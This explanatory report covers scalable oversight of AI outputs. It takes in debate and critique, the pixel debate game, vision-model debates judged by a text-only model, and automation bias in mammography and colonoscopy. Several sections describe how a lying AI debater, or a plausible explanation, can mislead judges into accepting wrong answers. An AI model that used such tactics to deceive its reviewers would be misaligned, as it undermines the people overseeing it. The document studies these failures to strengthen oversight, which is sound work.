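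| Common failures | The critic misses an error, or the reviewer accepts an invented one | The honest side misses the best evidence, or the judge stops too soon or follows a prior belief |

Critique is usually the better choice when an output could contain many separate errors and the reviewer can check each one. For example, a programmer can run the code, and an editor can look up a quotation. Each comment should identify the exact passage and explain how to confirm the problem. If reviewers can't check the comments, they can only judge whether the critic sounds convincing, which helps them little.

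Debate is more useful when there are two clear answers and the evidence is in a source that the reviewer can't see or that is far too long to look through. A lawyer might use it to decide whether a 2,000-page set of documents supports a claim. The system should verify quotations automatically, and the lawyer should be able to open the surrounding text, because an accurate quotation can still mislead. Debate seems less worthwhile when reviewers already have the relevant quotations and a few minutes to look through a short text, as they did in Parrish and colleagues' second experiment.

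The two methods can also work together. A critic first lists possible errors, and the reviewer settles the ones that are easy to check. If a serious criticism remains in doubt, one AI system defends the original answer on that point and another defends the criticism. This limits debate, the slower method, to a few disputes, but it can't catch an error the critic never raised.

AI critics and debates are unlikely to help when the reviewer can't check the criticisms, no source settles the dispute, and the AI systems know little more than the reviewer does. In that case, the organisation needs a specialist, a direct test, or more evidence before it relies on the answer.

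## Judging answers about images the reviewer cannot see or interpret

In the debates about science-fiction stories, judges could not read the story, but software confirmed that each quotation matched it word for word. A description of a picture can't be checked this way. *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information* (2026), a study with blind and low-vision people, gives this example of an AI description: "The image shows seat 12B under a green suitcase near the window." This description contains two errors but reads as smoothly as a correct one, and someone who can't see the photo has nothing to compare it with.

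Some reviewers can't see an image because they are blind, the image is too large to look through, or privacy rules forbid it. Others can see it but don't know what to look for. In both cases, an AI system can support its answer with a piece of the image as well as a description.

### The pixel game

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) tested this idea with a game about handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of small images with light strokes on a black background. Two players saw the whole digit, while the judge saw only the pixels they revealed. The judge was a small neural network trained to recognise digits from a few pixels picked at random. The players were search programs that tried out thousands of possible continuations before each move.

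1. One player names the true digit and the other names a false one.
2. The players take turns revealing one non-black pixel each, until the judge has seen four or six.
3. The judge picks whichever of the two digits it finds more likely.

The liar played a separate game for each of the nine possible false digits, and the researchers counted the image as a win for the liar if the liar won any of the nine games. They also tried a version in which the liar did not have to name a digit in advance and won if the judge chose any wrong one.

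| Pixels revealed | Judge's accuracy with random pixels | Honest player wins, liar names no digit | Honest player wins, liar names a digit first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), a shorter account of the same work, describes a game in which the digit was a 5 and the liar claimed it was a 6. The liar revealed pixels along the curve at the bottom, which both digits share. The honest player revealed pixels at the top right, where most 6s are blank, and the judge correctly chose 5.

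The players could choose which pixels to reveal, but the game copied those pixels directly from the image, so neither player could fake them. Like a verified quotation, a revealed pixel is authentic but can still mislead, as the bottom curve of the 5 could have done if the judge had seen nothing else. The opponent's role is to reveal what the liar leaves out. This helps less if the liar can keep changing the claim, which is why accuracy was much higher when the liar had to name a digit first.

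The liar succeeded most often by claiming the digit was an 8 or a 9. Irving and colleagues think this is because players could reveal only non-black pixels. The best evidence that a 5 is not an 8 is a black area where an 8 would have a stroke, and the honest player couldn't show it. A real system should therefore let both sides show empty parts of an image, since the dispute may be about something that isn't there.

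The researchers also played an informal version with people, in which the judge had to decide whether a hidden photo showed a cat or a dog. The players could say anything, draw rectangles to mark parts of the photo, and reveal one pixel each. For example, the honest player might say that the centre of a small rectangle is the cat's green eye. The liar replies that it is a blade of grass. The honest player points out that grass would also be green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. The liar has to keep inventing details until the players disagree about a single pixel, which the honest player then reveals.

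Irving and colleagues found it extremely difficult to lie in this game, even though the judge saw almost none of the photo. A player who knows that a claim about a pixel is false can reveal that pixel, so leaving it hidden suggests that the claim is true. But Irving and colleagues did not run a formal experiment, and everyone involved can easily recognise cats and dogs.

### A fairer comparison for the pixel game

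The digit experiment compared debate only with random pixels. A forum post, *quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments 2*, adds a comparison with consultancy, in which a single player names an answer and picks all the evidence. The judge sees four of the 36 cells in each image. The images include digits, clothing and small colour photographs.

The results depended on how the judge was trained. When it had trained only on random cells, a consultant that searched harder for persuasive cells named the right answer less often. The loss ranged from 3.1 percentage points on ordinary digits to 22.8 on a version altered to remove simple clues. Debate showed no such loss and was 4.8 to 22.9 points more accurate than consultancy. However, it was at most 2.9 points more accurate than averaging the judge's verdicts over random selections of cells.

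Other judges trained on the cells that the players chose, and could see which answer the first player had named. With these judges, debate had no clear advantage. On digits, consultancy reached 94.4% and the best version of debate 94.1%. The opponent seems to have helped mainly when judges had not learned to expect players to select the evidence.

Another forum post, *my personal research agenda version 1*, reports a better result for debate on digits. Debate recovered about 95% of the accuracy possible with the full image, compared with about 90% for consultancy. The judges in both posts were small programs, so neither post establishes how well people would judge. People know that an advocate selects evidence, but unlike the trained judges, they haven't practised on thousands of games with the right answers provided.

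### Two models that see the picture and a judge that does not

*Debating for Better Reasoning* (Adhikari and Lapata, 2025) tested debates about images in which the judge received the debaters' text but not the image. The debaters were four vision-language models, which take images and text as input and answer in text, with about seven billion parameters each. The judge was a text-only reasoning model with 32 billion parameters.

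The questions came from three datasets. MME has yes/no questions about what an image shows, MathVista has math problems that involve pictures, and MMMU has college-level questions from many subjects. The researchers used only yes/no and multiple-choice questions.

The models in each pair first answered the questions separately. They debated only when they disagreed, and each defended its own answer. Both wrote a detailed description of the image and then argued for two rounds. The judge read the descriptions and arguments, listed each debater's premises, and scored them for qualities such as relevance and credibility. It also checked whether the premises contradicted that debater's own description. On multiple-choice questions, it could reject both answers and pick another.

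For comparison, the researchers ran open consultancy on the same questions, in which one model described the image and defended its own answer for two rounds while the judge questioned it.

| Model | Own accuracy on disputed questions | Judge after consultancy | Judge after debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molmo-O | 30.7% | 46.5% | 59.3% |
| Molmo-D | 37.7% | 51.7% | 58.7% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 45.2% | 55.3% | 58.6% |
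| Qwen2.5-VL | 55.0% | 59.9% | 60.5% |

In consultancy, most of the models convinced the judge much more often than they were right, but in debate a model won roughly as often as it was right.

The researchers also trained two models on the judge's written reasoning and tested each on datasets left out of its training. Training on reasoning from debates raised the average accuracy of LLaVA-1.5, an older model that had not taken part, from 45.3% to 52.1%, while reasoning from consultancy lowered it to 43.4%. LLaVA-OneVision improved from 63.2% to 67.5% with debates and to 65.0% with consultancy.

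### Where the improvement came from

The large gain for Molmo-O is less impressive than it looks, because it was measured on questions where Molmo-O disagreed with another model that was usually better. Nearly half of the debates were about yes/no questions. On those, a judge who ignored Molmo-O and tossed a coin would be right half the time, well above Molmo-O's 30.7%.

A more useful comparison is with Qwen2.5-VL, the best model, since an organisation could simply use that instead. Debate improved on its answers by 5.5 points, but was only 0.6 points better than letting it argue alone. Judging by the number of debates, a typical pair of models disagreed on about 38% of questions, so a gain of 5.5 points on disputed questions amounts to about two points overall. Adhikari and Lapata found that both procedures made the results worse when one model was far better than the other, as Qwen2.5-VL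 was when paired with Molmo-O on the yes/no questions.

The judge also often failed to choose the right answer when one of the debaters had given it. The four models averaged 42% on disputed questions, and two models that disagree can't both be right, so one of the two debaters was right about 84% of the time if all pairs disagreed equally often. After debate, the judge averaged 59%. Choosing between the debaters at random would have scored 42%, and always recognising the right answer would have scored at least 84%.

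Some of the judge's success probably came from its own reasoning. It had more than four times as many parameters as each debater, and its only clear disadvantage was that it couldn't see the image. Once a model has described the triangle in a geometry problem, a strong reasoner may solve the problem without the arguments. The consultancy results fit this explanation, because the judge beat Qwen2.5-VL's own answers by 4.9 points without hearing from a second model. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal found that debate on code, logic and mathematics beat consultancy only if the judge was capable enough. A human reviewer who can't see the image may also be unable to do the mathematics.

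Another weakness is that the debaters wrote the descriptions themselves. Checking a premise against the same debater's description can expose a contradiction but can't show that either is true. A model that wrongly detects a dog can describe the dog in detail and then argue consistently from that description. Adhikari and Lapata acknowledge that an eloquent model could mislead the judge in this way. They suggest that future judges might see part of the image, as the judge does in the pixel game.

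The judge had two descriptions to compare in debate but only one in consultancy, so some of debate's advantage may have come from the second description rather than the arguments. Testing this would require a third condition, in which the judge reads both descriptions and both answers but no debate.

When both models make the same error, it never reaches the judge. If both misread a 6 mg label as 8 mg, they agree and no debate takes place. An organisation would need to check a random sample of the answers on which its models agree, just as it would check answers that an AI rater gave with high confidence.

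No people took part, so the experiment doesn't show whether a human reviewer could judge such debates. But it suggests that disagreement between models is a useful sign that an answer needs checking.

### Why seeing the image may not be enough

Letting the judge see the image seems likely to help. In experiments with text, *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) found that all the AI judges did best when they could read the source article themselves. But a judge who can see an image may still rely on what someone writes about it.

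*A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 vision-language models as judges of answers to questions about medical images, charts and other pictures. The judges always saw the image. For each answer, the researchers changed only the explanation that came with it. The main set had 96 wrong answers and 84 right ones.

| Share of answers the judges rejected | No explanation | Short justification | Step-by-step reasoning |
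|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 42.4% | 29.7% | 28.6% |
| Right answers | 23.3% | 12.6% | 11.7% |

Explanations made the judges more willing to accept both right and wrong answers, and did not clearly improve their ability to tell them apart. Overall accuracy fell from 58.3% by less than two percentage points. The drop was small because the judges also accepted more right answers.

Even when a judge had called an answer "definitely incorrect", a plausible explanation led it to accept that answer 36% to 39% of the time, compared with 10% for generic text that didn't address the question. Deliberately persuasive arguments were no more effective than ordinary justifications, so an AI system can have this effect without trying to deceive anyone.

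Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna were exceptions and rejected more wrong answers when they saw explanations. Warning the judges to be careful, or having them solve the question first, helped only a little, and not consistently. The judges were all AI models, so people might react differently. But people in Jain and colleagues' fact-checking study also accepted more of the AI's mistakes when they saw its reasoning and verdicts.

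*MJ1* (2026) presents an AI judge that first describes an image, then lists the claims in each answer, and finally checks those claims against its description. This order is meant to keep the judge from losing track of the image while it writes a long assessment. A person can do the same by making notes on the image before reading the AI's explanation.

Researchers can test whether judges use an image at all by changing the image and keeping the text the same. If the AI's answer says a car is red, they can recolour the car blue and see whether the verdict changes. *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge* (2026) warns that a judge may fail this test because it didn't look or because it looked and couldn't see the change. Someone testing human reviewers could ask afterwards what colour the car was. Reviewers who answer "blue" after approving "red" had trouble using what they saw,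 and they need different help from reviewers who can't tell the colours apart.

### How blind people check AI descriptions

Many blind and low-vision people regularly rely on AI descriptions of images they can't see. Alharbi, Lor and colleagues (2024), in *Misfitting With AI*, studied how blind people verify and contest AI errors. Chen, Iyer and Pavel (2025), in *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions*, list the main methods that research has found:

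- taking the photo again from another angle or against another background
- running the same image through several apps and comparing the results
- using touch or another sense
- looking for things that don't fit, such as an accordion in a kitchen
- asking a sighted person, especially when a mistake could be serious.

These methods still miss many errors. Hong and Kacorri (2024), in *Understanding How Blind Users Handle Object Recognition Errors*, met 12 blind and low-vision people in their homes by video call and gave them an app that could recognise 15 grocery items. The participants photographed the items, listened to the app's labels and tried to identify the wrong ones. On average, they found only half of the errors.

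The participants could hold every item, but some items, such as Coca-Cola and Diet Coke or two flavours of the same sparkling water, would have been hard to tell apart by touch. When the participants repeated the task, they decided faster but did not find a significantly larger share of the errors. They also became less certain whether labels were correct, mainly because the app gave inconsistent results for similar items. People can notice that an app is unreliable without knowing which of its labels are wrong.

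Descriptions of whole scenes give people more statements to check, and a blind person often can't touch what is in the picture. Chen and colleagues tested whether comparing descriptions helps. Fifteen blind and low-vision people considered nine difficult images, including blurry photos, diagrams and images that raised questions of taste. They had up to four minutes per image to point out anything unreliable in the descriptions.

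For three of the images, they received a single AI description. For another three, they received a list of nine descriptions, three each from GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. For the remaining three, an AI system merged nine descriptions into one and summarized where they agreed and disagreed. In one example, Claude called the main piece of furniture in a room a bed, while Gemini called it an armchair or couch.

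| | One description | List of nine | Combined version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims flagged per image | 0.53 | 2.24 | 2.62 |
| Incorrect or speculative claims flagged, in total | 18 | 69 | 91 |
| Sound claims flagged by mistake, in total | 5 | 17 | 13 |
| Perceived reliability (out of 7) | 5.78 | 4.76 | 3.93 |

People flagged about four times as many claims with the list as with a single description, and almost five times as many with the combined version. They did not become less accurate as they flagged more. Excluding matters of opinion and irrelevant comments, 78% of flags were justified with a single description, 80% with the list and 88% with the combined version.

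The improvement in finding errors is probably smaller than these figures suggest. Nine descriptions contain more errors than one, so participants had more to find. The results also count only the errors participants flagged, not those they missed, so we can't tell what share they caught.

In both comparison conditions, people based over 90% of their flags on inconsistencies. When they saw a single description, their most common reason for flagging it was a lack of detail, which shows that a description is incomplete but not that it is wrong. Comparing descriptions therefore gave people a better reason for doubt, but it can't reveal an error that appears in all nine.

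Asking the same model again mainly exposes errors that vary between attempts, so a reviewer is more likely to catch a mistake that one model makes every time by asking different models. Rewording the question can also reveal uncertainty. Chen and colleagues report that when Gemini was asked whether the clothes in an outfit matched, it answered that they didn't really match, but when asked whether they went well together, it called them a fairly standard casual combination.

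The combined version can also show how much support each statement has. For example, it might describe a table top as "marble (56%) or glass (33%) or wood (11%)". These figures are the share of descriptions that name each material, not the probability that the material is correct. If all three models tend to mistake glass for marble, most of the descriptions could be wrong.

*Beyond Being Accurate* (2026) cites research on ImageExplorer, which let blind people explore different parts of an image by touch. This made them more sceptical of AI errors than reading captions did. Exploring each part separately may make contradictions easier to notice, but people who are more sceptical don't necessarily find more errors.

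These studies support giving a reviewer who can't see an image several descriptions from different models, with the disagreements listed first. When the decision is important, someone who can see the image should check the disputed details. That person may not need to know the subject. For example, a sighted assistant can confirm that 6 mg is printed on a label without knowing whether it is the right dose.

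### Helping reviewers who can see but lack expertise

A sighted reviewer may need help finding or understanding the relevant part of an image. Suppose an insurance clerk has to judge an AI system's claim that a photo shows hail damage to a roof. The system could support the claim in several ways.

- **A marked region** is a box or outline on the original photo. It shows the clerk where to look and keeps the surroundings visible.
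- **A crop** is an enlarged piece of the photo. It makes small details easier to see but removes the context.
- **A heatmap** colours the areas that most influenced the model's answer. It may show that the model relied on the roof rather than the sky, but not what it took the marks on the roof to be. For blind users, a heatmap is another image they can't see.
- **Yes/no questions** ask about visible features, such as whether the marks are scattered across the roof or run in a line.

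If a program cuts the crop directly from the original photo, the AI system can choose what to show but can't change it, as with the pixels in the digit game. An image that the AI has redrawn or sharpened may contain details that weren't in the original. The clerk should also be able to open the full photo. A crop of one dent can't show whether similar dents cover the rest of the roof, and that pattern may distinguish hail damage from a dent made by a dropped tool.

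The crop also has to contain the right part of the image. *InCue* (2026) tested several ways for AI systems to choose crops for questions about objects in detailed images. With crops half the size of the image, the best method included the relevant object for 83.2% of questions, compared with 68.1% to 78.0% for the other methods. Even with the best method, a reviewer who saw only the crop would have lacked the evidence for about one question in six. This is especially dangerous when the AI claims that something is absent, because a crop that shows no roof damage only shows that this part of the roof is undamaged.

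Yes/no questions let people with different knowledge divide the judgment between them. A roofing specialist can decide in advance which visible features distinguish hail damage from other marks, and the clerk can look for those features in each photo. The clerk doesn't need to understand roofs, but the specialist has to confirm that the answers are enough to support a conclusion. If an AI system writes the questions, it may leave out the one that matters, as GPT-5-mini did when it split up the deception tasks in Xu and colleagues' study.

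The questions should also be limited to what the clerk can see, such as "Is the mark in the box lower than the surface around it?" Wording like "Can you see the hail dent in the box?" tells the clerk that the mark is a dent and that hail caused it. The list should include some questions whose answer would be "no" if the AI's claim were true, so that a clerk who says "yes" to everything will contradict the claim.

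These aids do not necessarily reduce over-reliance. A box around part of a photo can make an answer look well supported even if the box contains nothing relevant. Like written explanations, these aids probably help only when checking the answer takes less effort than working it out. A crop meets this condition if the dispute is whether a small sign says "exit", but probably not if the clerk doesn't know what hail damage looks like.

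An organisation can measure the effect of these aids by giving separate groups of reviewers the photo alone or the photo with a marked region, a crop or yes/no questions. Each group should see both right and wrong AI answers, as determined by experts who have inspected the roofs. Another group should see boxes in irrelevant places. Cai and colleagues used a similar control by attaching explanations from other questions, and all 14 AI judges became more likely to reject the answers. If human reviewers accept as many wrong answers with misplaced boxes as with correctly placed ones, the boxes are reassuring them without helping them check the answers.

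The organisation could also test a version of the pixel game that uses crops. One AI system would choose a crop that supports the claim of hail damage, and another would choose the strongest evidence against it, such as a part of the roof where the marks run in a straight line. Both crops would come directly from the photo, and the clerk could see what each system had left out. This would work only if the clerk could recognise the difference when shown both crops.

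## Reviewing medical scans, sound recordings and long video

Radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans, have the expertise that the insurance clerk lacks, but wrong AI advice can still mislead them. Researchers can measure this effect unusually well because a patient's later diagnosis often shows whether the radiologist was right.

### Wrong suggestions and experienced readers

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) on BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do next. Each mammogram came with a rating suggested by what the radiologists believed was a new AI system, but the researchers had simulated it. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

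| Experience | Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced group had worked for more than 15 years on average, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the radiology society that published the study. Even this group rated fewer than half of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong.

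A radiologist who accepted every suggestion would have given 28 correct ratings out of 40. At the rates in the table, inexperienced radiologists would get about 25 right, moderately experienced ones about 26, and very experienced ones 28 or 29. So most of the radiologists did worse than if they had accepted every suggestion, because they also rejected some correct ones.

All the mammograms came with suggestions, so the experiment doesn't show how well the same radiologists would have done alone. The simulated system was also wrong far more often than systems in clinical use, as Sánchez (2026) notes in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on doctors and AI. A wrong BI-RADS rating is not necessarily a missed cancer, since categories 1 and 2, for example, both describe benign results.

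*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* found a similar pattern in brain scans, though only among less experienced readers. Nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in artery walls) with and without AI. On scans where the AI had marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19.

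### When the AI misses a cancer

An AI system can also mislead a reader by marking nothing. *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) tested ten readers from the United Kingdom's breast-screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. They read 60 mammograms without AI, then again six weeks later with a commercial AI system that marked suspicious areas.

The set included 14 cancers that the AI had missed. Readers found a median of 71% of these (about ten) without AI and 39% (five or six) with it. Because the same people read the same images both times, this is better evidence of harm than a comparison between right and wrong suggestions. The unaided round always came first, but practice would normally make readers better at finding cancers in the second.

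Eye tracking showed that readers also fixed their gaze on fewer places per second when the AI had missed a cancer (0.44, against 0.47 without AI). This fits the idea that the lack of a mark reassured them, although the difference is small.

The AI's false alarms had the opposite effect from those in the aneurysm study. On 14 normal mammograms that the AI had wrongly marked, readers correctly cleared a median of 21% without AI and 39% with it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one of these mammograms, on which the AI made three marks that scored 35, 35 and 10 out of 100 for suspicion. Six of the ten readers wrongly flagged it without AI, and two did with AI. The low scores may have reassured the readers.

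The study was small, and the AI was wrong on 28 of the 60 mammograms, so readers may behave differently in ordinary screening. But the study suggests that tests of AI assistants should include errors the assistant fails to mention, as well as wrong advice.

### Remedies that researchers have tested

AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports on an experiment led by Filippo Pesapane at the European Institute of Oncology in Milan. Six radiologists read 200 mammography exams three times, at least a month apart. They first read them without AI, then with AI ratings, and then with both ratings and heatmaps. The researchers secretly changed 30% of the AI ratings by one category.

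When radiologists saw an altered AI rating before deciding, they followed it 36.1% of the time. When they gave their own rating first, they still switched from a correct rating to the AI's wrong one in 33.9% of cases. Giving their own rating first therefore seems to have offered little protection against the AI's errors.

With heatmaps, the two figures fell to 17.8% and 17.2%. This result is more encouraging than the research on written explanations, perhaps because a radiologist can quickly compare a heatmap with the image. But the heatmap round always came last, so familiarity with the images or the AI's mistakes might explain part of the improvement.

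Another remedy is to tell reviewers where a judgment came from. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026), four radiologists reviewed mammograms on which a first reader had already drawn boxes. The first reader was either an AI system or another radiologist, chosen at random, and the four radiologists knew which in half the cases. They corrected a mistake in 19.1% of readings when they knew and 13.6% when they didn't.

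Second readers were also better at correcting the AI's mistakes than another radiologist's, mainly because they dismissed more of its false alarms. But the AI raised so many false alarms that final accuracy was lower when the AI read first (80.8%, compared with 85.0% when a human did). Across all the readings, second readers removed 193 of 394 false alarms but found only 20 of 52 missed cancers.

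Training doctors about AI may not be enough to keep its errors from affecting their reasoning. Sánchez describes a trial in which 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six written cases with suggestions from a language model. Those who received suggestions with errors planted in three of the cases reasoned less accurately than those who received unaltered suggestions. The course didn't prevent this effect, but because every physician had taken it, the trial can't show whether the course reduced the effect.

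In another experiment that Sánchez cites, the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether they thought it came from an AI system or a human expert.

### A screening trial with more than 100,000 women

These experiments used unusually high error rates, so they can't show whether AI help does more good than harm in practice. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) tested this in Sweden's national screening programme by randomly assigning women to AI-supported screening or to the standard procedure, in which two radiologists read each examination (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*).

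AI-supported screening worked as follows:

1. The AI gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10.
2. One radiologist read examinations with scores from 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10.
3. The radiologists could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, the AI also marked suspicious areas, but radiologists had instructions to read the images before turning on the marks.
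4. The AI flagged examinations with the very highest scores as "extra-high risk". Radiologists were supposed to recall these women for further tests unless the AI's finding was obviously a false alarm.

This differs from confidence-based routing because a radiologist read every examination. The AI only decided which ones needed a second reader.

| | AI-supported screening | Standard screening |
|---|---|---|
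| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Recalls that were false alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |

AI-supported screening found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings and almost the same number of false alarms. The time saved may be less than 44%, because the trial counted readings rather than minutes. In the British eye-tracking study, the median reading took 25 seconds when the AI showed no marks and 34 seconds when it showed four or more.

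Radiologists recalled only 38.9% of the women the AI flagged as extra-high risk, despite the instruction to recall most of them. This kept false alarms down, but the figure alone doesn't show how many of the flagged women they didn't recall had cancer.

### What the later cancers showed

An interval cancer is one diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening round, or within two years if no further round is due. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI-supported screening and 1.76 with standard screening.

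The researchers had decided in advance that AI-supported screening would be acceptable if they could rule out an increase of 20% or more in the rate of interval cancers. The ratio of the rate with AI to the rate without it was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the trial met this condition. The difference was not statistically significant, so the trial did not show that AI reduced interval cancers. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* has the headline "Fewer missed cancer cases", which is true of the counts, but the difference could be due to chance.

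The trial also measured sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening found:

sensitivity = cancers found at screening ÷ (cancers found at screening + interval cancers)

This gives a sensitivity of 338 ÷ (338 + 82), or 80.5%, with AI support and 262 ÷ (262 + 93), or 73.8%, without it, a statistically significant difference. But sensitivity can rise even if the extra cancers would never have caused harm. AI-supported screening found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer interval cancers followed. Many of the other extra cancers might have appeared at a later screening, and some might never have made the woman ill.

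Hernström and colleagues found some evidence against the more worrying explanation. Most of the additional cancers were small and invasive, and they found no increase in the lowest-grade cancers confined to the milk ducts, which are the most likely to be harmless. But the trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or overdiagnosis, which is the diagnosis of cancers that would never have caused harm.

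The trial tested the scores, the marks and the choice between one and two readers together, so it can't show which helped. It also used one AI system in one part of Sweden. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* compares the trial with two other prospective studies. Replacing one of two radiologists with AI increased the number of cancers detected by 4% in one study, and adding AI to a single radiologist increased it by 13.8% in the other. The benefit seems to vary with the procedure and setting.

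MASAI's results are compatible with the experiments on automation bias, because AI can help radiologists find more cancers overall while making them much worse at finding the ones it misses. Suppose an AI system marks 90 of 100 cancers. With its help, radiologists find 85% of those 90 instead of 75%, a gain of nine cancers. Of the ten it misses, they find 39% instead of 71%, a loss of about three. Screening therefore finds about six more cancers overall.

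### Why outcomes that arrive later help

When a radiologist and an AI system disagree about a mammogram, a biopsy can settle which is right, though a second radiologist's opinion may not. Two years of follow-up can also reveal cancers that everyone missed. These results don't depend on the reviewers' opinions and weren't available during the original review, so researchers can use them to score a review procedure even on cases that no expert could judge reliably at the time.

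The follow-up has to include the people reviewers cleared. If a hospital checked only the women it recalled, it would learn about false alarms but not missed cancers. A bank that reviews AI loan decisions has a similar problem, because it finds out whether accepted applicants repay but not whether rejected ones would have.

A later outcome is also not always evidence of an earlier mistake. Some interval cancers were not visible at screening and grew afterwards. Random assignment makes this less of a problem when comparing procedures, because such cancers should be about equally common in both groups. But to judge one radiologist's decision, someone would have to re-examine the old mammogram.

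Hospitals can also use old scans with known outcomes to test a new AI system. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes a test of Google's AI on 115,973 British mammograms with 39 months of follow-up. The AI detected 25% of the interval cancers. Radiologists using the AI might not have found all of those cancers, because they might have dismissed some of its marks.

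In the same study, researchers then ran the AI at 12 screening sites without letting it affect patients' care. The new images differed enough from the old ones that the researchers had to adjust the AI's threshold for flagging a scan. Waiting for outcomes takes years, so a hospital also needs quicker checks, such as tracking how many scans the AI flags and how often radiologists overrule it.

### Correcting text that an AI has drafted

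An AI system can also draft the report on a scan for a radiologist to correct. Checking the draft claim by claim won't reveal a small tumour the draft omits, and the British readers' results suggest that radiologists may overlook what the AI doesn't mention.

The physicians who were given a language model's suggestions with planted errors had a related task, but they were diagnosing written cases. In another trial that Sánchez describes, 50 physicians worked through complex written cases with or without GPT-4. Their median diagnostic reasoning scores were 76% with it and 74% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Physicians evidently don't always benefit from accurate AI-written advice, even when they have time to read it. Neither trial shows how many errors radiologists would catch in a draft report, or how much time the draft would save.

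A hospital can test this by planting errors in some drafts. The errors should include false statements, omissions and wrong recommendations, because a radiologist who describes a scan correctly may still accept the wrong next step. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates on Clinical Decision-Making* scored trainee radiologists separately on their image ratings and their plans for the patient.

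Suppose radiologists take ten minutes to write a report from scratch and seven to correct a draft. Over 100 reports, drafts save five hours. If 20 of the drafts contain a serious planted error and the radiologists correct 15 of them, five faulty reports remain. The hospital should compare those five with the number of reports that contain a serious error when the same radiologists write 100 from scratch. It also needs to count any mistakes they add to correct drafts.

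### AI help with live video

Colonoscopy shows how AI can help a reviewer with video. A doctor guides a camera through the patient's bowel while an AI system marks possible adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. The doctor can check a mark immediately by looking more closely at that spot.

In a trial with 685 patients, doctors found at least one adenoma in 54.8% of patients with AI help and 40.4% without it, according to Sánchez. In a second trial, with 1,058 patients, the rates were 29.1% with AI help and 20.3% without it. Neither trial measured whether fewer patients later developed bowel cancer.

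Relying on this help may weaken doctors' own skills. At four Polish centres, doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of colonoscopies in the three months before the centres introduced AI, and in 22.4% of those done without AI in the three months afterwards. Differences in the patients or the season might explain some of this drop, because the researchers did not assign AI use at random.

Research on live ultrasound is less advanced. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* notes that no comparable experiment has yet given ultrasound operators deliberately wrong AI suggestions during a scan.

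### What people miss when they don't play the whole recording

A doctor doing a colonoscopy watches the whole video anyway, but reviewers of long recordings usually want to avoid playing all of it. Checking an AI summary of a one-hour recording that way takes an hour.

Suppose the council officer has an AI summary of an hour-long public meeting about the roundabouts. The system could provide three kinds of help:

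| Help | What it lets the officer do | What it can lose |
|---|---|---|
| Timestamps | Go straight to the moment behind a statement | Events the summary omits, and later remarks that change the meaning |
| Transcript | Search the whole meeting and read it quickly | Tone, pauses, gestures and anything shown on screen |
| Clips | Hear and see selected moments | What happened before and after each clip |

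If a resident says "Well, that's a brilliant idea" sarcastically, a summary based on an accurate transcript might still list the resident as a supporter. The officer would need to hear the remark to catch this. Transcripts can also contain errors. If an AI system drops the word "not" from a transcript and then summarises that transcript, the summary will match the transcript but not the recording.

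Video has similar problems. A silent clip might show people turning their heads but not the shout from off screen that made them turn. A few still frames might show a glass on a table and then on the floor, without showing who knocked it off. No clip can reveal an event that happened outside the camera's view and made no sound.

Some recordings also take expertise to interpret. A person who hears a clip of a faulty engine may not know what the noise means, just as the clerk may not recognise hail damage. Playing a clip of a normal engine for comparison could help, but only if someone has confirmed that the second engine is normal and of the same type.

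A statement such as "nobody objected" is especially hard to check because no single moment can confirm it. The officer could search the transcript for objections, but would have to listen to the whole meeting to be sure.

### How much a spot check can find

Suppose the AI describes each 30-second clip of the meeting, and three of the 120 descriptions are wrong. The officer plays 12 randomly chosen clips, which takes six minutes, and compares each with its description.

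The officer will miss all three errors only if all three are among the 108 clips that the officer didn't pick. The chance of this is:

(108/120) × (107/119) × (106/118) = 0.727

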